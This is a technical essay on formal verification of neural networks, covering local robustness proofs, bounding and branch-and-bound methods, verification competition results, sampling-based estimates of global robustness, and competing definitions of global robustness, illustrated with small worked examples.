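# Beyond local robustness: global safety, other network architectures and explanations in neural network verification

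## What a verifier proves about a neural network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves. It belongs to formal methods, a field of computer science that researchers used to prove properties of programs and computer chips long before they applied it to neural networks. Testing runs a network on one input at a time, whereas a verifier tries to prove that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a region, which normally contains infinitely many.

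Interest in such proofs grew after researchers found that tiny changes to an image can alter a network's answer. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed to green. Testing would reveal this error only if the test set contained the altered picture.

Verifiers prove requirements that are easy to write down, such as that small changes to a picture don't change the network's answer, or that a credit decision doesn't depend on a sensitive feature of the applicant. Proving that an animal classifier recognises dogs as dogs and cats as cats would require a definition of which pictures show each animal. Bollig (2026) observes in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* that writing down which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do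 it would probably not need the network. A verified network can therefore still misclassify animals.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer takes the vector v from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of Wv + b. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit is active when its input z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, in which case it outputs 0. A classifier gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest score.

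Here is about the smallest interesting case. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units, which also appear in the worked example of Kwiatkowska and Zhang, are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The output is y = h1 + h2, and the answer is "high" if y exceeds 1 and "low" otherwise. (To match the definition of a classifier, let y be the score of "high" and the constant 1 the score of "low". The margin, meaning the highest score minus the second highest, is then the distance between y and 1.)

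Because x1 + x2 is never negative on these inputs, h1 = x1 + x2. The unit h2 adds x1 − x2 when x1 is larger than x2, and nothing otherwise. So y is 2·x1 when x1 ≥ x2 and x1 + x2 when x1 ≤ x2, which means y = max(2·x1, x1 + x2).

Trained networks do not come with such a formula. Bollig illustrates this with two networks, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. In the first, all the nonzero weights are 1 or −1, and the network computes exactly the larger of its two inputs, as anyone can confirm on paper. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It appears to approximate the maximum, but even three thousand tests would not show how large the error could be on other inputs.

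A specification is the exact statement that a verifier is meant to prove. It consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, and it holds if every input that satisfies the precondition produces an output that satisfies the postcondition. An input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the specification.

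In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) call robustness the property that the field has discussed most. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a given number ε, if it gives the same class to every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, usually measured as the largest change in any single feature. Under that measure, every feature may change by up to ε independently of the others, so the region is a box centred on x. Kwiatkowska and Zhang also require the class to be the correct label of x, so their definition applies only to labelled inputs.

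At the input (0.9, 0.2), the small network outputs 1.8, which is classified as "high". With ε = 0.1, the precondition is that x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.0 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, and the postcondition is y > 1. At (0.55, 0.2) the output is 1.1, also "high", but the range for the same ε includes (0.45, 0.2), which is a counterexample because y = 0.9 there. The distance from an input to the nearest input with a different classification is called the maximal safe radius. It is 0.4 at (0.9, 0.2), since x1 has to fall to 0.5 before the classification changes, and only 0.05 at (0.55, 0.2).

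### Bounding the output

The simplest way to cover infinitely many inputs at once is to calculate with intervals instead of numbers. On the box around (0.9, 0.2), the sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.9, 1.3] and the difference x1 − x2 lies in [0.5, 0.9]. Both intervals are positive, so both units are active and output their inputs unchanged. Adding the two intervals shows that y lies in [1.4, 2.2]. The lower end exceeds 1, so these few additions prove that the output is "high" for every input in the box.

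The interval is correct but wider than necessary. On this box y equals 2·x1, so its true range is [1.6, 2.0]. For y to reach 1.4, x2 would have to be 0.1 in the first hidden unit and 0.3 in the second at once, which interval arithmetic allows because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs.

The proof succeeds here despite the slack. At (0.65, 0.4), again with ε = 0.1, the network is also robust, but the slack prevents the method from proving it. Intervals give a lower bound of 0.9 on y, although y never falls below 1.1 on that box.

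A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe network as safe, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound because the true output always lies inside the computed interval. It is incomplete because a proof can fail on a safe network when the interval is too wide.

A better method keeps a formula in x1 and x2 and inserts numbers only at the end. The two units are active throughout both boxes, so the formula is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, and the bounds are exact. A ReLU network is linear on any region where no unit switches between active and inactive, and a linear function is easy to bound over a box.

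### Unstable units

Now let the region be the whole square, with x1 and x2 anywhere from 0 to 1. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so the first unit never becomes inactive. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so the second unit is unstable. Its input is negative in part of the region and positive in the rest, and no single linear formula describes the unit over the whole region. Interval arithmetic gives h2 the range [0, 1] and y the range [0, 3], but the true range of y is [0, 2].

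A relaxation replaces the bent graph of the unstable unit by straight lines above and below it. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. With l = −1 and u = 1 it reads h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and adding x1 + x2 gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is at most 2.5 on the square. This is tighter than 3 and still above 2. The excess comes from the gap between the upper line and the real graph, and a verifier that relaxes many units in many layers adds up many such gaps.

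Splitting into two cases removes the gap. When x1 ≥ x2, the second unit is active and y = 2·x1, which lies in [0, 2]. When x1 ≤ x2, the unit outputs 0 and y = x1 + x2, which also lies in [0, 2]. The two cases cover the square, so y lies in [0, 2] everywhere on it.

The difference can decide a local query too. At (0.4, 0.4) the output is 0.8 and the answer is "low". For ε = 0.08 the second unit is unstable, and only the split brings the upper bound below 1:

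| Region | Intervals | Linear relaxation | After splitting (true range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2), ε = 0.1 | [1.4, 2.2] | [1.6, 2.0] | [1.6, 2.0] |
| (0.4, 0.4), ε = 0.08 | [0.64, 1.12] | [0.64, 1.04] | [0.64, 0.96] |
| the whole square | [0, 3] | [0, 2.5] | [0, 2] |

Branch and bound turns this into an algorithm. The verifier computes bounds for the region and stops if they prove the postcondition. Otherwise, it picks an unstable unit, creates one subproblem in which the unit is active and one in which it is inactive, and computes bounds for each. With few inputs, it can split the input region in two instead. It keeps splitting any subproblem whose bounds don't prove the postcondition, and usually searches for counterexamples at the same time. For a ReLU network, the process must end, because the network is linear on a subproblem with no unstable units, so nothing remains to relax.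 Branch and bound on ReLU units is therefore complete, at least in theory. The running time depends on the number of splits, which tighter bounds reduce.

### Reluplex and the price of case splits

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) came to the same case analysis from logic in *Reluplex*. Their program is an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether any assignment of values satisfies a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints describe the input region, the layers of the network, and the negation of the postcondition, so an assignment that satisfies all of them is a counterexample. If no such assignment exists, the specification holds.

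The query for the claim that y stays below 2.2 on the whole square contains the bounds on x1 and x2, the equations for h1, h2 and y, and the negated claim y ≥ 2.2. If the second unit is active, the constraints imply 2·x1 ≥ 2.2, which contradicts x1 ≤ 1. If it is inactive, they imply x1 + x2 ≥ 2.2, which is impossible because x1 and x2 are each at most 1. Neither case has a solution, so the claim is true.

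Each of those cases is a set of linear constraints, which the simplex algorithm, a decades-old standard method, can solve. But a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n cases, one for each combination of active and inactive units, and for 300 units that number has 91 digits. Reluplex is designed to avoid enumerating them all. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, which may temporarily violate the equation output = max(0, input). It then repairs violated bounds and ReLU equations one at a time, in the way the simplex algorithm repairs violated bounds, and only occasionally splits a unit into its two cases. In the experiments, many units never needed to be split.

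Earlier dedicated tools handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 units each, from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

They also showed that the problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it takes only one run of the network. But deciding whether a counterexample exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and no known algorithm solves all such problems without exponential time in the worst case. So every known complete verifier can be impractically slow on some inputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether those inputs come up in practice.

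### How large the verified networks are

The best evidence on that comes from VNN-COMP, a competition that has run every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. They award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for no answer, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported on thirteen tools and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN, which combines relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won both times. The α is the adjustable slope in the lower line of the relaxation, and the β part feeds the conditions created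 by splits back into the bounds. Vibecheck came second in 2026. Its developers had a coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months.

Some of the 2026 results, counting for each set of networks the tool that settled most instances:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
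| ResNet for TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 200 |
| two ResNets for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |

The ACAS Xu row shows the field's progress. In 2017, some of these queries took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

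The top row needs more caution, because parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16, with 138 million parameters, is large by the standards of verification, but its specifications range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 values, and a query about one pixel leaves most of the network's units stable. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The number of unstable units is a better guide. One of the 2026 benchmarks illustrates this with a network rewritten so that stable units become unstable while the function stays exactly the same, which makes the same property harder to verify. The largest network was also VGG16 in 2025, so the maximum size did not grow between the two competitions.

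A deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition helps show how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and bounds the output by relaxation, but never splits. On the CIFAR-100 networks, it found all 33 counterexamples that the winner found but produced no proofs, while the winner produced 127. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branch and bound, because the benchmark excluded images that a basic relaxation could prove. On a set of malware classifiers without that filter, the simple entry produced 120 proofs and the best tools produced 121.

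A new benchmark in the same report suggests where the limit now lies. It uses six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, which should make them easier to verify. While preparing it, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local robustness queries, with 1,000 seconds for each, and 2,994 ended without an answer. The worst of the six networks classifies 85.37% of its test images correctly. The verifier proved that 60.28% of the images were both classified correctly and robust to a change of ε = 2/255 in every pixel value, and it ran out of time on 14.33%. A good part of the gap between the first two figures may therefore consist of images that nobody has been able to decide, rather than images on which the network is known to be fragile. In the competition itself, the best tool settled 38 of 60 queries, which Kaulen had chosen to include many of the hard ones.

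A proof that a verification method is sound doesn't rule out bugs in the program that implements it. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its author attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The organisers' long-term remedy is to require tools to support the verdict "no counterexample exists" with a proof that others can check.

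### What a local proof leaves open

Every local robustness proof in these competitions covers a small region around one chosen input, so it does not establish safety over all inputs, including those nobody thought to check. Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention global robustness, the stability of a network's answers over the whole input space, but leave it out of their survey. Verifying one small region at a time is not an obvious way to prove safety over all inputs, and a definition that covers every input is difficult to state.

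The methods described so far also rely on a fixed number of layers and, mostly, on ReLU units. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, transformers multiply computed values by one another, and graph networks take inputs whose structure can change. Meng and colleagues list more complex models and more complete verification among the directions for future work.

Finally, a proof that a network's answer stays the same does not explain why the network gives that answer. *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), a survey of a related family of methods, lists interpretability as an open challenge alongside scalability and completeness, and suggests building explanation techniques into verification tools. The third question is whether an explanation of a network's decisions can help to verify the network, and what kind of explanation that would have to be.

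## Why verified neighbourhoods do not add up to a safe network

Each proof covers only one neighbourhood, so a developer who verifies the network around every input in its test set could still be wrong to conclude that the network is safe. *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Kwiatkowska, 2019) describes a similar practice, in which researchers usually estimate global robustness by averaging local robustness over the test set.

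We can infer a network's safety from verified neighbourhoods only if they contain the inputs it will receive in use, or if its behaviour inside them reliably predicts its behaviour outside. The network's unchanging answer within each neighbourhood must also be correct.

### Covering the input domain

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. Each image is a point with 784 coordinates between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.1, a neighbourhood is a box at most 0.2 wide in every coordinate, so it fills at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of the input domain. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so verifying the neighbourhoods of all of them would cover at most about one part in 10^544 of the domain.

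For the two-input network from the first section, 5² = 25 boxes cover the input space, and a verifier could check them in a moment. But seven of the 25 proofs would fail, because those boxes contain both "high" and "low" inputs. Every tiling will include at least one failed proof unless the classifier always gives the same answer, because the boundary between classes must lie somewhere in the tiled space.

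Faster verification helps only a little. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, which verifies neighbourhoods in batches of up to eight. BaVerLy takes each neighbourhood through the first layers separately, then joins those on which the network performs similar computations and tries to prove the whole batch robust with one query. If this fails, the solver identifies one neighbourhood that may not be robust, which BaVerLy checks separately while it continues with the others. On sets of 100 images of the same class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the neighbourhoods one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, cutting the time from 24 hours to 6. This is a useful saving when verifying a test set, but it lowers the exponent in 10^548 by less than 1.

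Covering only the meaningful images, and not the noise that makes up nearly all of the domain, would require a formal description of those images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that such a description generally does not exist. The verified neighbourhoods don't cover the meaningful images either. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the distance from every MNIST test image to its closest neighbour in the test set, and the smallest distance was 0.33. Two neighbourhoods with ε = 0.1 overlap only if their centres are at most 0.2 apart, so none of the 10,000 neighbourhoods overlap. No test image therefore lies in the neighbourhood of another, and there is little reason to expect that a newly written digit would lie in one.

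Filling the gaps with larger boxes doesn't work well. In one experiment, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen drew a single box around the neighbourhoods of several images of the digit 0 and everything between them. This approach proved at most two neighbourhoods robust in ten hours. BaVerLy, which joins the neighbourhoods only in a later layer of the network, settled all 98 in 1.36 hours.

### A failure between the checks

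A one-dimensional example shows what can hide in a gap. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, let the correct answer be "go" everywhere, and let the network compute

y = ReLU(x − 0.24) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(x − 0.26).

The network outputs "stop" if y is positive and "go" otherwise. Up to x = 0.24, all three units are inactive and y = 0. From x = 0.26 onwards, all three are active and their contributions cancel, so y is 0 again. Between these two points, y rises to 0.01 and falls back, so the network wrongly outputs "stop".

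We verify the network around test points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each with ε = 0.03. The neighbourhoods closest to the spike are [0.17, 0.23] and [0.27, 0.33]. No unit is unstable in either, so even a simple verifier that keeps formulas in x succeeds at once. All eleven proofs succeed and are correct. Together, the neighbourhoods cover 60% of the domain, and the spike lies in the other 40%.

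In one dimension, we can close the gaps simply by enlarging the neighbourhoods. At ε = 0.05 they would meet, and two of the proofs would fail. For the reasons above, this does not work in 784 dimensions.

### Robust answers can be wrong

If the network misclassifies the centre of a neighbourhood, a local robustness proof guarantees the same wrong label throughout that neighbourhood. In the extreme case, a network that answers "1" for every image passes every robustness query for every ε, but it is right on only the 1,135 of 10,000 MNIST test images that show a 1. Similarly, a network that may decline to answer can satisfy global robustness by declining every input, as *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

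Verification papers usually guard against this by counting only correctly classified inputs, but the resulting percentage can be high even when the network is inaccurate. One of the networks that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verified classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 50 of the first 100 test images correctly, and 49 of those were robust at ε = 0.001. The certification rate was therefore 98%, although the network misclassified half of the 100 images.

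Even if the network classifies the centre of a verified neighbourhood correctly, it may be wrong elsewhere in the neighbourhood, because the true class may change there. Calling the neighbourhood safe therefore assumes that the true class stays the same. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) made this assumption explicit and used it to look for regions larger than the neighbourhood of one input. The method groups labelled inputs into clusters by distance and keeps splitting any cluster with mixed labels until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster then defines a region around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of its members from the centre. The hypothesis is that all inputs in this region share the cluster's label, and the verifier Reluplex checks whether the network gives them that label. Rules that describe many of a network's decisions at once are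 another possible source of such regions.

Gopinath and colleagues grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs for one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which gave 7,100 clusters with more than one member. They checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. They reported 18 as safe and found counterexamples in six, while the checks on another 12 timed out for some or all of the wrong labels. None of the ten clusters they checked on MNIST was completely safe, and in eight of them Reluplex found a counterexample for every wrong digit.

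The proofs for the 18 safe clusters also cover only a small part of each cluster. The clustering used Euclidean distance, which Reluplex cannot encode, so the proofs measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the five inputs. For the same radius, the resulting region fills only about 5% of the Euclidean ball. The label hypothesis is also unproven. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that if the training data are unrepresentative, the cluster's label and the network's label can match and both be wrong.

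### What a random sample can establish

The best reply to this argument is that safety in use depends only on inputs that are likely to occur. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that worst-case definitions are too strong for networks that nobody is attacking, and proposed probabilistic robustness instead. Their condition applies to two inputs x and x′ drawn at random from the real-world distribution that lie within ε of each other. With probability at least 1 − p, the outputs must differ by at most a fixed multiple k of the distance between the inputs. A failure on a pair that practically never occurs is then acceptable.

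A similar idea rescues the test set, provided that it is a random sample. Draw n inputs independently from the distribution that the network will face, and verify the neighbourhood of each. Let p be the unknown probability that a fresh input from this distribution fails, meaning that its neighbourhood contains a change of class. Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

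(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If p were larger than ln(1/β)/n, this probability would be smaller than β. So if all n inputs pass, we can conclude with confidence 1 − β that p is at most ln(1/β)/n. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, this bound is 4.6/10,000, or about 0.05%.

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, so the 10^548 boxes no longer matter. The argument also covers the spike, because a uniformly random x falls within 0.03 of it with probability 0.08, so 56 random test points have a 99% chance of including at least one that fails. The eleven points above missed the spike because they were few and evenly spaced.

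In practice some inputs nearly always fail, if only because they lie close to a class boundary. In the two-input network, 28% of uniformly random inputs fail at ε = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, covers this case. If s of m random inputs pass, then with confidence 1 − β the true pass rate is at least

s/m − √(ln(2/β)/(2m)).

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses this step to generalise from certified examples to a whole population. If 9,000 of 10,000 inputs pass and β = 0.01, the population's pass rate is at least 88.4%. With only 100 inputs, a common number in verification experiments, the margin of error is 16 percentage points.

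Safety targets can be far stricter than these figures. For critical functions such as flight control, aviation standards allow a failure probability of at most 10^−9 per hour, and Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* to certify AI systems against such thresholds. If the target were 10^−9 per input, a developer would need 4.6 billion verified inputs with no failures. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl suggest for planning the sample size, would require about 2 × 10^18 inputs.

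The bound is also an average over the whole distribution. If one class makes up 0.05% of the inputs, the network could fail on every input in that class without violating the bound in the example above. The sample also has to be independent of the network, so it can't include inputs that developers used for training or for choosing the best of several trained networks.

### How much depends on the training run

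That last condition matters because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks that differed only in their seed for each of two tasks, MNIST and detecting frost in images of the Martian surface. They stopped training when a network reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per query.

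The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. The share of images with a robustness proof varied far more. To find out whether seeds that gave more proofs on some images would do the same on others, Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and calculated the correlation between the networks' results on each.

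| Task | ε | Mean share verified | Standard deviation across seeds (percentage points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

A verification result applies only to the weights that were verified. A developer who retrains the network can't assume the result still holds, even if the data, code and accuracy are the same.

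Le and Cao draw two further conclusions that seem less secure. The first is that seed variance undermines the progress reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, whose largest improvement was 9.85 percentage points. But those papers propose special methods for making networks more robust, and variance under these methods could be smaller. Le and Cao used ordinary training and chose values of ε at which the share verified was changing quickly. The second conclusion is that seeds that score well may not do so on new data. This rests on the low correlations for Mars, but with 50 images in each half, chance alone can shift a network's score by several points, about as much as the seeds differ. With ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

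### Estimating global robustness by sampling

Several tools use the sampling argument to score a whole network. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates, for each class, the probability that a random change of at most ε to an image of that class shifts the network's score for the class by less than δ. For each sampled image that the network classifies correctly, gRoMA tries many random changes, fits a normal distribution to the results, and calculates the probability from the fitted curve. It then averages over the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the error.

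Levy and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per class, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.07. Each class took less than 21 minutes. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. For airplanes, they deliberately used only pictures of Airbus A320s, so that score applies only to A320s. The error analysis is also weaker than it looks. It allows an error of 5 percentage points, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst classes. It also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a range that contains every possible local score, but they estimated this range from the spread of the scores they measured. If one assumes only that the scores lie between 0 and 1, 100 images give no useful guarantee for a 5-point error.

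A bigger limitation is that gRoMA measures random changes, not the worst ones. Suppose a score is the sum of 784 pixel values, each multiplied by 1 or −1. If every pixel changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the score typically moves by about 16ε, which is one standard deviation. If an attacker picks the worst direction for every pixel, it moves by 784ε, or 48 standard deviations. No feasible number of random samples would include such a change. Levy and Perl, whose certification proposal relies on gRoMA, state that it gives no guarantee against attackers, and that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system.

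*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) samples inputs but looks for the worst change around each one. For each input, it records the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest input with a different class. A single sample then bounds the share of inputs with confidence of at least τ that are not robust within ε, for every confidence threshold τ and distance ε at once. Because the bound uses only two numbers per input, the required sample does not grow with the size of the image or the network. Bounding the joint probability of "confident but not robust" by 10^−4 still took 989,534 images, whereas the simple formula above would need about 46,000 for a single combination of τ and ε fixed in advance.

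The method was tested in 230 runs on 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters, and the bounds held on separate test images in 211 runs. However, the guarantee is no stronger than the local check it relies on. In 150 of the runs, including all those on the largest networks, that check was an attack algorithm, which can miss a closer counterexample. The test images were also validation images with added noise, so they weren't truly independent samples.

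*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws its inputs from a generator program, so its results hold for whatever that program produces. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) derives lower and upper bounds for a sampled quantity that it calls tower robustness. The newest method, from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), makes checks fast enough for everyday use. It starts from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how clearly one class wins. For an ImageNet classifier, this guarantee took 1,950 runs of the network per image. The new method needs only one run, and uses a calibration sample to ensure that, on average, it approves at most 5% of future inputs despite an attacker having changed their class. The single-run check approved 56% of the images, compared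 with 70% for the full procedure. The 5% limit applies to the average over all inputs, and not to any particular input, class or subgroup.

### Changed conditions and attackers

All these guarantees assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the sample. Blohm and colleagues calculated what happens when they don't. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. If q bounds the probability of "confident but not robust" in the sample's distribution, and at least a share m of inputs is confident, then the failure rate among confident inputs is below q/m without a shift, and below

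(q + Λ)/(m − Λ)

with one. In their main setting q is 0.0001 and m is 0.01, so the bound is 1%. A shift of Λ = 0.001 raises it to 12%, and a shift of 0.005 pushes it above 100%, where it excludes nothing. A camera that moves from summer to winter could easily exceed that, and in practice nobody knows Λ exactly.

The bound from n verified neighbourhoods still applies to an attacker who has to start from an ordinary input and can only perturb it, because each proof covers the worst perturbation. With the figures above, such an attacker would fail on at least 99.95% of starting points. But an attacker who is free to choose the starting point can deliberately pick one from the remaining 0.05%, however rarely it occurs in normal use.

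Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen searched for the smallest margin that guarantees robustness for a given class and perturbation, meaning that the perturbation cannot change the class of any input in the domain with at least this margin. A sample gives only a lower limit on this threshold. This limit is the largest margin among the sampled inputs that fail. Their search, which covers the whole domain, produced lower limits 9.2 times as high as those from test images and 25.6 times as high as those from random inputs. A permitted change could therefore flip inputs that the networks classified with a far larger margin than any failing input in the samples. Some of these inputs may look like noise to a person, but an attacker may be free to submit noise. Ruling out such failures requires a condition on all pairs of nearby inputs in the domain.

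## What it could mean for a classifier to be globally robust

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of global robustness. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field's papers and standards in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* and found that the meaning varies from study to study. A draft ISO/IEC standard distinguishes local robustness, over specific regions of the input space, from global robustness, over the whole space. This distinction establishes where a classifier must be robust, but not what robustness requires there. The obvious requirement is impossible to meet, so every definition in use weakens it in some way.

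### Why the obvious definition fails

The obvious definition demands local robustness at every input in the domain D:

for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then x and x′ have the same class.

On a connected domain, such as the unit square or the set of all images with pixel values from 0 to 1, only a classifier that always gives the same answer can satisfy this definition. Suppose that inputs a and b have different classes. We can walk from a to b in a straight line, in equal steps no longer than ε. By the definition, each point has the same class as the point before it, so b must have the same class as a, which is a contradiction. This argument applies to any network, however it works and however well it was trained, and a smaller ε only means more steps.

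In the two-input network, we can move from (0.2, 0.2), which is classified as "low", to (0.9, 0.2), which is classified as "high", in steps of 0.1. The output is 1.0 at (0.5, 0.2) and 1.2 at (0.6, 0.2), and the classification changes between these two points.

If the domain is connected but not convex, the straight line may leave it, but a chain of short steps still links any two points. The argument can fail only if the domain is made of separate pieces. An application form with a yes/no field has such a domain, because no short step leads from "yes" to "no". *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two fairness verifiers that rely on this and compare only inputs within the same piece. As a result, a continuous feature, such as income, is never allowed to change the answer by itself. The argument still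 applies to digital images. Their pixel values are usually multiples of 1/255, so the images form a grid of separate points, but short steps still link them for any ε of at least 1/255.

### Two runs instead of one

Local robustness is a safety property, meaning a single run of the network can show a violation. The class of the chosen input is already known, so one nearby input with a different class is a complete counterexample.

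The global requirement fixes neither input. Neither the run on (0.6, 0.2) nor the run on (0.5, 0.2) violates it alone. Showing the violation takes both runs, which makes this a 2-safety property. Such properties are a kind of hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of a system to one another. They are familiar from computer security, where, for example, one shows that a program does not leak a secret by comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Athavale and colleagues treat fairness the same way, requiring that two applicants who differ in gender, and hardly at all in anything else, get the same answer.

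A verifier therefore has to reason about pairs of inputs. For the two-input network, that means four input variables instead of two.

### Limiting how far the scores can move

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that local robustness also requires someone to choose a suitable ε for each input. An input deep inside a class should tolerate a larger change than one near a boundary. Their global definition uses a single ε and limits the scores instead of the classes:

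for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then every class score changes by less than δ.

A classifier with several classes can satisfy this, because one score can overtake another without any sudden jump.

In the two-input network, y = max(2·x1, x1 + x2). If each input changes by at most ε, then 2·x1 and x1 + x2 each change by at most 2ε, and so does the larger of the two. For ε = 0.1 the output changes by at most 0.2, so the definition holds for any δ above 0.2. The class therefore cannot change for inputs whose output is more than 0.2 from the threshold, which fill 72% of the square. The other 28% are exactly the inputs that fail local robustness at ε = 0.1, so here we can find every locally robust input from the output limit alone.

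Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that users of a classifier want its class to stay the same, which a limit on output change does not capture. If every score changes by less than δ, the difference between two scores changes by less than 2δ, so an input keeps its class if its top score leads the others by a margin of at least 2δ. But the steepest part of the network determines δ, even if it is far from any decision boundary.

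For example, a network could have one input x between −2 and 2 and two class scores, x + 99·ReLU(x − 1) and 0. Above x = 1, the first score rises by 100 for each unit of x, so a change of 0.1 in x can move it by 10. The output limit therefore guarantees an unchanged class only for inputs with a margin above 10, which means x above 1.09. But a change of up to 0.1 can alter the class only for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1.

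### Allowing the network not to answer

Another solution is to give the classifier an extra class, "no answer", for inputs near a boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* defines a classifier as globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, unless at least one gets "no answer". The other classes are then separated by strips of "no answer" at least ε wide.

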